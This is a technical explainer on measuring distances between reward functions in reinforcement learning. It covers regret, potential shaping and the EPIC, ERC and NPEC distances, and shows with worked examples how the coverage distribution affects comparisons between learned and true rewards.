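# Distances between reward functions and their dependence on a coverage distribution

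## Rewards, policies, regret and the need for a distance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and designers must express everything they want from the agent through this function. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody can write the function down with confidence. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note that even inserting a peg using camera pixels usually requires a learned reward.

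Researchers therefore infer reward functions from data, such as demonstrations of the task or people's preferences between two recordings of behaviour. This learned reward stands in for the true reward, which captures what the user wants. Because the two seldom match exactly, researchers need to know how far apart they are and whether that distance predicts how badly an agent trained on the learned reward will behave. The main proposals include EPIC, a distance that can be computed without training an agent, and the STARC metrics, a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on an agent's possible losses. Each distance depends on a choice of which situations to compare the rewards on, how the environment is assumed to behave, or both.

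### Returns, occupancy and regret

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics (the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition.

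A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory. The return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by the discount factor γ to the power t, so that later rewards count for less. The starting state, the policy and the dynamics may all be random, so we compare policies by their expected return, J(π), which is the average return over this randomness. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

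For example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and can stay or cross at each step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Crossing from left to right has a reward of −1, staying in the right room has a reward of 1 per step, and everything else has a reward of 0. If the robot crosses once and then stays, its return is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = −1 + 9 = 8.

There is another way to do the same sum. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each transition, with later visits discounted:

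η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy makes the transition s, a, s′ at step t).

The table gives the occupancy of each possible transition under three policies, next to its reward.

| Transition | Reward R | Stay left | Cross once, then stay | Keep crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay, left | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| left, cross, right | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5.26 |
| right, stay, right | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| right, cross, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
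| Expected return | | 0 | 8 | −5.26 |

Each occupancy column adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Multiply each occupancy by the reward in the same row, add up the column, and the expected return appears at the bottom. This works in general. The expected return is a sum over time of discounted probabilities multiplied by rewards, and collecting all the terms that belong to the same transition turns it into

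J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′),

with the sum now running over transitions. In the language of linear algebra, expected return is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to split the evaluation of a policy in two: the occupancy depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, and the remaining step is linear in the reward. Most of the theory of reward distances rests on that split. It also has a plain consequence, which is that an error in the reward of a transition matters to a policy only in proportion to how often the policy goes there.

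Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one. Staying left forever has a regret of 8 compared with crossing once. Whether 8 is a lot depends on the units: multiply every reward by 100 and the regret becomes 800, although the robot does exactly what it did before. Normalised regret removes the units by dividing by the gap between the best and the worst achievable true return. In the two rooms the best is 8 and the worst is −5.26, so the gap is 13.26 and staying left has a normalised regret of about 0.60. The scale runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a fall from the best policy to the worst. (If every policy earns the same return, the gap is zero and the ratio has no value. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get round this by multiplying by the gap on the other side of their inequalities.)

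### The trouble with testing a reward by training on it

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and note that the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations already used it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as widely adopted, with true reward, success rate and training efficiency as the main measures. The method is appealing because it measures behaviour, and the purpose of learning a reward is to produce good behaviour.

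However, the method confounds the quality of the reward with the quality of the training. If the learned reward matches the user's preferences perfectly but the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it, the reward will fail the test, a false negative. Yu and colleagues also warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of optimisation algorithm and to randomness in the environment.

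Careful experiments can reduce this problem but not remove it. *ARS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for robots, compares several systems using the same initial policy, training budget, evaluation and fixed set of recorded behaviour. However, each reward system keeps a different part of the recordings for training, so the policies learn from datasets of different size and composition. The comparison is a fair test of which system is most useful with that trainer, but a less direct test of which reward is closest to correct.

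False positives are the more worrying fault, and better training does not prevent them. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. In the test environment the agent goes to A, as it should, and the learned reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

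Suppose the true reward for reaching A, B and C is 10, 5 and 0, the learned reward is 10, 0 and 5, and nothing further happens after the choice. While A is available, the policy trained on the learned reward has a regret of 0. Once A is gone, the agent chooses C and gets a true return of 0, which is the worst possible, while the best achievable is 5. Its normalised regret rises from 0 to the maximum of 1, even though the learned reward, the policy's training and the user's wishes have not changed.

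The two rewards already disagreed about B and C before A disappeared, but an optimal policy never went to either, so observing it could not reveal the disagreement. Comparing every pair of policies would have revealed it, because moving from B to C increases the learned reward but reduces the true reward by 5 out of a possible 10, a normalised regret of 0.5.

The difficulty of training policies is a further reason to look for another test. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) deals with long tasks and continuous states, where training any policy takes a lot of computation and deriving an optimal one is intractable. It instead compares rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. Because the coefficient reflects the whole ranking and not only the top trajectories, the paper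 argues that it is a strong measure if the set is sufficiently large and diverse, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

All direct comparisons are limited because they need something to compare the learned reward with. The true reward is known on a benchmark but rarely elsewhere. When it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This is sensible only to the extent that the methods do not share the same mistake.

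### Why Euclidean distance fails

When states and actions are finite, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each transition, so we can compute the Euclidean distance between two reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reject this distance because it can be large for two rewards that order all policies identically and tiny for two that order them in opposite ways.

Both failures occur in the two-room example. The reward R has the entries −1 and 1, and zeros elsewhere. The Euclidean distance between R and 100R is about 140, yet both rewards rank the three policies the same way. Their returns change from 0, 8 and −5.26 to 0, 800 and −526, so crossing once is still the best policy and crossing endlessly is still the worst. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are only about 0.028 apart, some 5,000 times closer than the first pair, but the best policy under one is the worst under the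 other.

A useful distance must therefore be able to assign zero to two reward functions whose numerical values differ. Such a distance is called a pseudometric. It is never negative, it is zero between any object and itself, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from X to Z is at most the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Unlike a metric, it can also be zero between distinct objects.

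One possible distance between two rewards is the largest difference in expected return between them under any single policy. Adding a million to R for the transition "left, stay, right" gives a different function, but that transition never happens, because staying never changes the room. Every return is therefore the same, and the distance is 0. The distance between R and 100R is still 792, so this pseudometric does not solve the problem of scale. Choosing a good pseudometric requires deciding which differences between rewards to ignore.

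### The three changes that leave the ordering of policies alone

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every expected return by that number too, as with R and 100R above, so the order of the returns stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose Φ is 0 in the left room and 10 in the right. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for crossing to the right, which rises from −1 to 8. It adds 9 − 10 = −1 to the reward for staying on the right, which falls from 1 to 0. It adds 0 − 10 = −10 to the reward for crossing back and nothing to the reward for staying left. The robot now gets its positive reward for entering the right room instead of for staying there. The returns are still 0 for staying left, 8 for crossing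 once, and 5.26 × 8 − 4.74 × 10, or about −5.26, for endless crossing.

This is because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds γΦ of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. In the long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains. If Φ had been 5 on the left, every return would have dropped by 5, and the order and regret would not have changed. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, when γ is 0.9, setting Φ to −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward for each transition.

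Rescaling both rewards to length 1 before taking the Euclidean distance removes differences in scale, but not those due to shaping. After rescaling, R and its shaped version are still about 1.70 apart, where the greatest possible distance is 2, although every policy earns exactly the same under both. The reward distances in this literature therefore begin with canonicalisation, which replaces all rewards that count as equivalent with a single representative before measuring anything.

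S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. For example, a lift might take its passenger from the ground floor to the first floor with probability 3/4 and to the basement with probability 1/4. One reward function gives 4 for arriving at the first floor and 0 for the basement. Another gives 0 and 12. The expected reward for riding the lift is 3 under both, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Redistribution also permits any change to the rewards of transitions with probability zero, like the million for "left, stay, right".

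Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no other changes preserve the ordering. Their result assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, every state is reachable, and the dynamics and discount factor are fixed. Two reward functions then put all policies in the same order if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, in any order, can turn the first into the second.

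One direction follows from the examples. The other takes a counting argument, which goes as follows.

1. Average each reward over the next states, which leaves one number for each pair of state and action. Redistribution does not affect these averages, so it drops out of the problem. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|·|A| numbers left.
2. Do the same for occupancy. Skalse and Abate show that the occupancy vectors of all policies contain exactly |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 linearly independent ones. This leaves |S| − 1 independent directions in which the averaged reward can change without altering the return of any policy.
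3. Potentials that average to zero over the starting states supply |S| − 1 such directions. They therefore account for every change that keeps all returns equal.
4. To get from equal returns to equal orderings, recall that expected return is linear in occupancy. Two linear functions that order an open region of points identically can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor is scaling, and potential shaping can produce the constant.

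The two-room example has four averaged rewards, and the three policies in the table have linearly independent occupancy vectors. This leaves one direction in which the rewards can change without changing any of the three policies' returns. That direction is +9, −1, −10 and 0, which is the shaping worked out above.

The theorem concerns the whole ordering of policies, which is a stricter standard than sharing an optimal policy. In the test environment of the earlier example, the true and learned rewards have the same optimal policy, since both send the agent to A, but they order the policies differently, and no combination of the three changes will turn one into the other. The right ordering is enough as long as the environment doesn't change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a related result. With the dynamics and discount factor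 fixed, the rewards recovered by its method give the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, at almost every state in the data. The paper leaves exact recovery for purposes such as evaluating policies under different dynamics or discounting.

### Coverage, support and three kinds of shift

We can compare two rewards on every transition in a two-room environment, but a robot with a camera has too many possible transitions for this. In practice, we compare rewards on a sample of transitions drawn from some distribution, called the coverage distribution. Its support is the set of transitions to which it gives positive probability. The comparison gives no direct information about whether the rewards agree outside the support.

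Suppose the only data come from a robot that always stayed in the left room, so the support is the single transition "left, stay, left". R and −R both give this transition 0, so they are identical on the data, even though they order the policies in opposite ways.

Real evaluations involve milder versions of the same choice. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces a method called R4 and reports the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between its learned rewards and the true reward in three simulated control tasks. R4 scores 0.72 for a walking figure and 0.63 for a standing humanoid, ahead of all four rival methods on both. It scores 0.60 for a running cheetah, where the best rival reaches 0.88. The trajectories compared are those encountered during training, so the scores are evidence about the learned reward only in the region that training visited. A policy that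 later left that region would rely on parts of the reward that had not been evaluated.

An agent can end up outside the covered region, or in a part of it with little coverage, in three ways. The first is a change in policy, which can have this effect even if the environment stays the same. Training on a learned reward leads the agent to favour transitions with high learned reward, and these may be rare or absent in the data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to scoring a learned reward on a test set for this reason, since optimising the reward necessarily shifts the distribution and the test set only measures accuracy on the old one.

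The starting states can change too. If the robot begins in the right room, the policy of staying put earns 10 and never produces a transition in the left room. This change is harmless for rewards that order policies identically, because two rewards that share an ordering for one distribution of starting states share it for all of them (Skalse and Abate, 2024). But two rewards that only share a best policy from one starting state may have different best policies from another. For example, an agent that starts behind a one-way door and can't reach A must choose between B and C, which the two rewards may rank differently.

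Finally, if the dynamics change, two rewards that ordered policies the same way may no longer do so. Positive scaling and potential shaping don't depend on the dynamics, and Gleave and colleagues define equivalent rewards using these two alone, so equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and starting states. S′-redistribution, however, preserves expected values only under the transition probabilities it was calculated for. The lift example shows this if we add a staircase that always leads to the first floor and pays 3.5 under both rewards. With the original lift, riding is worth 3 under either reward, so taking the stairs is better. If the lift wears out and goes to the basement half the time, riding becomes worth 2 under the first reward and 6 under the second, so the stairs are best under the first reward and riding is best under the second.

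## EPIC, a distance computed without training a policy

Positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policies under any dynamics, so a distance that ignores only these two changes doesn't require a model of the environment. Gleave and colleagues designed such a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They believed it was the first quantitative way to evaluate reward functions without training a policy. EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical version that shaping doesn't change, then measures how closely the two canonical versions correlate over a sample of transitions.

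### Removing the effect of shaping

To canonicalise a reward, the user picks a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A. Let S and S′ be two independent random states from D_S, and let A be a random action from D_A. Two averages go into the formula. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, and let M be the average of m(s) over states drawn from D_S:

m(s) = E[R(s, A, S′)] and M = E[R(S, A, S′)],

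where E averages over the random S, A and S′. The canonically shaped reward is then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Now suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. If the average potential is F, shaping changes m(s) by γF − Φ(s) and M by γF − F. The three correction terms undo this as follows:

- The term −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γF. The Φ(s) cancels the −Φ(s) from the shaping.
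- The term γm(s′) changes by γ²F − γΦ(s′). The −γΦ(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′) from the shaping.
- The term −γM changes by γF − γ²F, which cancels the remainders of the other two.

The remainders cancel because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential, F. The term −γM also centres the reward. In their slides on the method, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the shaped version of R in which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

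To check this numerically with the two-room robot, let D_S and D_A be uniform and γ be 0.9. Each room has four combinations of action and next room, and the formula averages over all of them, including two that are impossible, such as staying in the left room and ending up in the right one. Under R, the average reward is −0.25 from the left room and 0.25 from the right, so M is 0. The shaped copy uses the same potential as before, 0 on the left and 10 on the right. Its averages are 4.25 from the left room and −5.25 from the right, so M is −0.5.

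| Transition | R | Shaped copy of R | Canonical version of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay, left | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| left, stay, right (impossible) | 0 | 9 | 0.475 |
| left, cross, left (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| left, cross, right | −1 | 8 | −0.525 |
| right, stay, right | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |
| right, stay, left (impossible) | 0 | −10 | −0.475 |
| right, cross, left | 0 | −10 | −0.475 |
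| right, cross, right (impossible) | 0 | −1 | −0.025 |

For crossing to the right, the original reward gives −1 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.525. The shaped copy gives 8 − 0.9 × 5.25 − 4.25 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is also −0.525. The two also agree in the other seven rows, and the four canonical values for each room add up to zero.

### Comparing the canonical rewards

The comparison needs a coverage distribution D over whole transitions. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards on transitions from D. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between them:

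D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with anything, so this step removes differences in scale. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which proposes a rival distance, also uses canonicalisation to deal with shaping and the Pearson distance to deal with shift and scale.

The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, and 1 when ρ is −1. Unrelated rewards, with a correlation of 0, have a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71, rather than 1. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found distances of 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards on two sets of tasks. The square root also spreads out the low end of the scale, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

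Suppose the robot's learned reward correctly gives 1 for staying in the right room but omits the penalty for crossing. Its canonical values on the four possible transitions, in the order of the table, are about −0.11, 0.11, 0.86 and −0.36. If D makes these transitions equally likely, the correlation between these values and the canonical values of R is 0.86, and the EPIC distance is 0.26. Under both rewards, crossing once and then staying is best. But endless crossing is worse than staying left under R and equally good under the learned reward.

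Gleave and colleagues also give the distance a geometric form. Write ‖X‖ for √E[X²], with the average taken under D. This is a weighted L2 norm, meaning a Euclidean length in which each transition counts in proportion to its probability. Then

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = ½ ‖ C(R_A)/‖C(R_A)‖ − C(R_B)/‖C(R_B)‖ ‖.

The EPIC distance is half the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1. This matches the Pearson distance because, if both rewards average zero, ρ is the average product of the two normalised rewards. The squared distance between them is then 1 + 1 − 2ρ, and half the square root of that is √((1 − ρ)/2). Skalse and colleagues give the same proof in terms of angles, with ρ as the cosine of the angle between the two weighted rewards.

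The proof requires the canonical rewards to average zero under D. Canonicalisation guarantees this only if D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S respectively. Skalse and colleagues point out this condition, which they say the original paper left somewhat ambiguous. In the robot example, both formulas give a distance of 0.30 between R and the learned reward when all eight transitions are equally likely. When D is uniform over only the four possible transitions, the canonical learned reward averages 0.125, and the geometric formula gives 0.29 while the Pearson formula gives 0.26. Each room and each action has probability one half in both cases, so matching these separate probabilities isn't enough. EPIC is defined by the Pearson formula, which works with any D on which both canonical rewards vary.

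### The role of impossible transitions

Gleave and colleagues deliberately evaluate rewards on transitions that cannot happen in the training environment, since a different deployment environment may make them possible. The drawback is that arbitrary numbers on impossible transitions can influence the result. If someone changes the reward of a single transition (x, u, x′) by a positive amount λ, the paper shows that the correction terms change by as much as

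λ · (1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x′).

The earlier example added a million to the reward for "left, stay, right". This changes the correction by up to 1,000,000 × 1.45 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 362,500, which is far larger than any other number in the table. Even if D contains only the four possible transitions, the EPIC distance between R and the altered copy is about 0.69, close to the value for unrelated rewards, although every policy earns the same under both. Gleave and colleagues recommend giving D_S and D_A broad support to limit the influence of any one transition. In an environment with many states, this makes D_S(x′) small and therefore shrinks the whole product, but it doesn't help when many transitions have unusual rewards.

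### Proved properties and the use of a proxy

EPIC is a pseudometric and never exceeds 1. Rescaling either reward by a positive constant or adding potential shaping doesn't change the distance, so rewards that are equivalent in this sense are at distance 0. This invariance holds because canonicalisation makes shaped copies identical and correlation ignores scale. The triangle inequality holds because the Pearson distance is half the distance between two standardised variables. The exception is a reward that consists only of shaping, for which the distance is undefined because the canonical version is zero everywhere and correlation with a constant is undefined.

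Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret of optimal policies, which requires D to cover the transitions those policies make. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case normalised regret.

The triangle inequality has a practical use when the true reward is expensive to evaluate, for example because each evaluation needs a person's judgement. The builders of a benchmark can pay for a finite number of evaluations once and use them to fit a proxy reward R_P whose distance from the true reward R is at most ε. Everyone else can then compare a learned reward R̂ with the proxy, because

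D_EPIC(R̂, R) ≤ D_EPIC(R̂, R_P) + ε.

If ε is 0.05 and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, the triangle inequality puts its distance from the true reward between 0.05 and 0.15. A second learned reward at 0.18 from the proxy is between 0.13 and 0.23 from the true reward. These ranges overlap, so the benchmark can't determine which learned reward is closer. Two learned rewards can be ranked reliably only if their distances from the proxy differ by more than 2ε. The benchmark's builders also have to establish ε under the distributions that later users will use, since a proxy may fit well on one set of transitions and badly on another.

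### Four rewards on a three-by-three grid

Gleave and colleagues first illustrate EPIC on a nine-cell grid, which is small enough for them to compute the distance exactly. They use uniform distributions for D_S and D_A. Their coverage distribution makes every state-action pair equally likely, and the grid's deterministic rules set the next state.

Two of the rewards, Sparse and Dense, look very different when drawn on the grid, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, and the EPIC distance between them is 0.

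Path and Cliff are at a distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. When the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same optimal policy, so training a policy on each would not tell them apart. If the grid is slippery, the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction, and under Cliff the route through the middle row risks a fall into a cell with a reward of −4. If that risk is large enough, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row and accept a penalty of −1, which differs from the best policy under Path.

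If we simplify the middle route to a single risky step with probability p of slipping, its expected loss is 4p, so the best route changes to the detour, which loses 1, once p is above 1/4. When p is 0, the agent never falls, so the −4 has no effect on the best route. EPIC detects the difference even on this deterministic grid because the coverage distribution includes the step into the cliff.

### Two simpler distances as baselines

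No established methods existed for Gleave and colleagues to compare EPIC with, so they devised two.

Episode return correlation (ERC) compares two rewards by their returns over whole episodes. The user samples trajectories, calculates the return of each one under both rewards, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of these returns, and ERC summarizes such a plot as a single number. This is sensible because two rewards have the same optimal policies if multiplying the returns under one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the returns under the other.

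ERC has trouble with shaping when the starting state is random. Shaping subtracts Φ of the starting state from the return, which is a harmless constant if every episode starts in the same place. Otherwise it shifts some episodes more than others. Consider four equally likely episodes in the two rooms, two starting on each side, where the robot either stays put or crosses once and then stays:

| Episode | Return under R | Return under the shaped copy |
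|---|---|---|
| Start left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Start left, cross once | 8 | 8 |
| Start right, stay | 10 | 0 |
| Start right, cross once | 0 | −10 |

The correlation is 0.63 and the ERC distance is 0.43, although the rewards are equivalent. A larger potential can distort the distance more. If the same huge potential for the right room is added to two unrelated rewards, it dominates both lists of returns and pushes the ERC distance between the rewards towards 0. Adding it to one reward and subtracting it from the other pushes the distance towards 1.

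Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) measures how close any reward equivalent to R_A can get to R_B, using the average size of their difference, or of a power of it, over the coverage distribution. NPEC keeps R_B fixed because if equivalents of both rewards were allowed, both could shrink towards zero and every distance would be 0. It then removes the scale of R_B by dividing by the result obtained when a zero reward replaces R_A.

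This treats the two rewards differently, so the distance can depend on their order, and NPEC is therefore not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, neither of which the agent can leave, a single action and no discounting. R_A is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and R_B is 1 in both. Halving R_A gives 0 and 1, which matches R_B in one state, so the NPEC distance is 0.5. In the other direction, no rescaling of R_B gets closer to R_A than a reward of zero does, so the distance is 1.

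NPEC is also hard to compute. Outside small environments, Gleave and colleagues approximate it by training a neural network to represent the potential, along with a scale and a constant. If the training stops short of the best match, the result is wrong, and it can be too high or too low because NPEC divides one approximate quantity by another.

### PointMass

Gleave and colleagues tested all three distances on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to try to reach the origin. They compared five hand-written rewards. The sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. They tested each with and without a quadratic penalty on acceleration. The fifth reward is minus the distance from the origin. The coverage distribution came from a policy that takes random actions.

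Sparse and dense rewards with the same penalty setting are equivalent, so the distance between them should be 0. EPIC's estimates for both such pairs were below 0.001. For one pair, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58, although the full matrix of results in Gleave and colleagues lists an NPEC value of 0.22 for the same pair in the opposite order. For the other pair, NPEC gave 0.04 and ERC gave 0.55. The ERC distance between two rewards that differ in the acceleration penalty was 0.11, much smaller than its distance for either equivalent pair. EPIC gave a distance of 0.51 for rewards that differ in the penalty.

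All five rewards make 25 ordered comparisons, counting each reward with itself. The paper's appendix gives the cost of doing them all:

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies on the rewards | 4 hours 6 minutes (estimate) | – |

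The main text gives a longer time for NPEC, 31 hours. On either figure it is the slowest method and the least precise.

Most of EPIC's computation goes into the averages in the canonical reward. The program draws one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and one batch of states and actions, then evaluates the reward for every combination of the two. With 32,768 samples in each batch, that is about 1.07 billion evaluations, against 6.55 million for ERC. The smaller batches need about 17 million. Evaluation is fast for a formula such as "minus the distance from the origin", but a large neural network that takes a noticeable time to score each transition would make EPIC slow with the larger batches. With those batches, EPIC is only about twice as fast as training policies, so a large time saving depends on accepting the rougher estimate from the smaller ones.

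The equivalent pairs in PointMass differ by shaping, which EPIC removes by design, so its success on them mainly confirms that the sampling works. They can't show whether 0.51 is meaningfully better than 0.63. On the grid, NPEC puts one reward, Penalty, between 0.98 and 1.0 from all the others, while EPIC spreads the same comparisons between 0.66 and 1.0. In two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, NPEC often exceeds its theoretical maximum of 1, while ERC gives reasonable results because the rewards have similar shaping. In Hopper, EPIC puts every pair of a running reward and a backflipping reward at about 0.71, as if they were unrelated, but ERC puts them closer together when both reward movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues accept that ERC may be attractive in some circumstances, but they warn against using it alone.

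### EPIC in later work

Yu and colleagues recommend distances of this kind for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards, and several papers from 2026 use EPIC this way. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the distance between the true reward and rewards from vision-language models. Fine-tuning reduced this distance in every environment. The paper presents this as a sign that the reward itself improved and that the trained policies were not just exploiting accidental shaping.

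*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a simplified version of EPIC to score predicted rewards against true ones. Its rewards depend only on the state, so EPIC becomes a direct function of their Pearson correlation. If R(s, a, s′) is r(s), then m(s) is also r(s), and the first and third terms of the canonical reward cancel, leaving γ times the difference between r(s′) and the average of r. Correlation does not depend on the factor or the shift, so canonicalisation only moves the comparison to the next state. However, the benchmark calculates a distance for each trajectory and averages the results. A predictor could therefore use a different scale on every trajectory and still get a perfect score, although a policy choosing between those trajectories would need a common scale.

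*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests whether the distance predicts success. It studies four methods that revise a reward function over five rounds, and it compares the best reward from each round with a reference reward. On ten robot tasks, the distance stayed at about 0.2 for three of the methods and about 0.3 for the fourth. On four simulated movement tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45. These are well below the distances for random rewards, but further rounds did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. The distance also did not predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on the robot tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, although it was as strong as 0.4, positive or negative, on individual tasks.

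This result is consistent with the theorems. Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still be far apart, as Path and Cliff are on the deterministic grid, so a policy can learn the task from a reward that differs considerably from the reference. The transitions in this study also came from a competent policy, so they leave out many of the mistakes that a policy makes early in training. Still, the result is a reason not to use EPIC to choose between rewards that are all moderately close to the reference.

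## How the coverage distribution changes the measured distance

To compute an EPIC distance, the user chooses three distributions. Two of them, D_S over states and D_A over actions, are for removing shaping. The third is the coverage distribution D over whole transitions, on which the user correlates the canonical rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that when removing shaping, the user draws the state, action and next state independently, so many combinations are impossible. For the correlation, by contrast, the user draws all three together, usually from recordings of some policy, so every transition has actually happened.

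### What each distribution does

D_S and D_A determine which of the many equivalent versions of a reward becomes the canonical one. Equivalent rewards share a canonical version for any D_S and D_A, so their distance is always 0, but changing D_S or D_A can increase or decrease the distance between rewards that are not equivalent. D determines how much each disagreement between two canonical rewards counts toward the distance.

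The two-room robot example shows both effects. The table compares the true reward R with the learned reward that omits the penalty for crossing. D_A is uniform throughout.

| D_S | Coverage distribution D | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both rooms equally likely | Four possible transitions, equally likely | 0.26 |
| Left room 90% | The same | 0.30 |
| Right room 90% | The same | 0.19 |
| Both rooms equally likely | Crossing once, then staying | 0 |
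| Both rooms equally likely | Endless crossing | 1 |

Changing D_S moves the distance moderately, while changing D moves it from 0 to 1 with the same two rewards. The last two rows are extreme because each policy makes only two kinds of transition. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. One policy's transitions are crossing to the right and staying there, and both canonical rewards are higher for staying, so the distance is 0. The other policy's transitions are the two crossings, and one canonical reward is higher for going right while the other is higher for going back, so the distance is 1. Real coverage contains many more transitions, but the distance still depends on which ones it includes.

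Skalse and colleagues remark that the geometric formula for EPIC no longer holds when D differs from the other two distributions. The Pearson definition still gives a pseudometric, and shaping still cancels.

A smaller mismatch can arise within the canonicalisation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that if S and S′ have different distributions, canonicalisation leaves a shaping term equal to γ times the difference between their average potentials. This term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation.

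### Rare transitions and uncovered states

Changing the reward of one transition (x, u, x′) by λ changes the correction terms by as much as λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x′), as the previous section stated. The result follows from the two averages in the canonical reward:

- The average reward for leaving x, m(x), changes by λ · D_A(u) · D_S(x′), because D_A(u) · D_S(x′) is the probability of drawing that action and that next state.
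- The overall average, M, changes by the same amount multiplied by D_S(x).
- For a transition that leaves x for another state, the correction contains −m(x) − γM. Both changes push it in the same direction, and together they give the maximum.

Because M is the same for every transition, it does not affect the correlation, so Gleave and colleagues drop it from their program. The remaining change, in m(x), affects only transitions in D that enter or leave x. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 in a single reward changes m(x) by 0.0025, but if every reward for leaving x has the same error, m(x) changes by 1.

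Gleave and colleagues also mention a state with zero probability under both D_S and D. No sampled transition starts or ends there and no average includes it, so its reward doesn't affect the distance. Adding the state to D_S alone only partly solves this. Rewards for arriving there then enter the averages m(s), but rewards for leaving it enter only M, which doesn't affect the correlation.

### Four learned rewards in a maze

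Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards. They trained one network by regression on the true reward's values and another on preferences between short trajectories. The other two rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One depends only on the state, and the other depends on the state and action.

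The coverage came from three policies. One took random actions, and one was an expert trained on the true reward. The third switched between them with a probability of 0.05 at each step, so it followed each for about 20 steps at a time on average. D_S and D_A were the state and action frequencies in each set of recordings, so they changed along with D.

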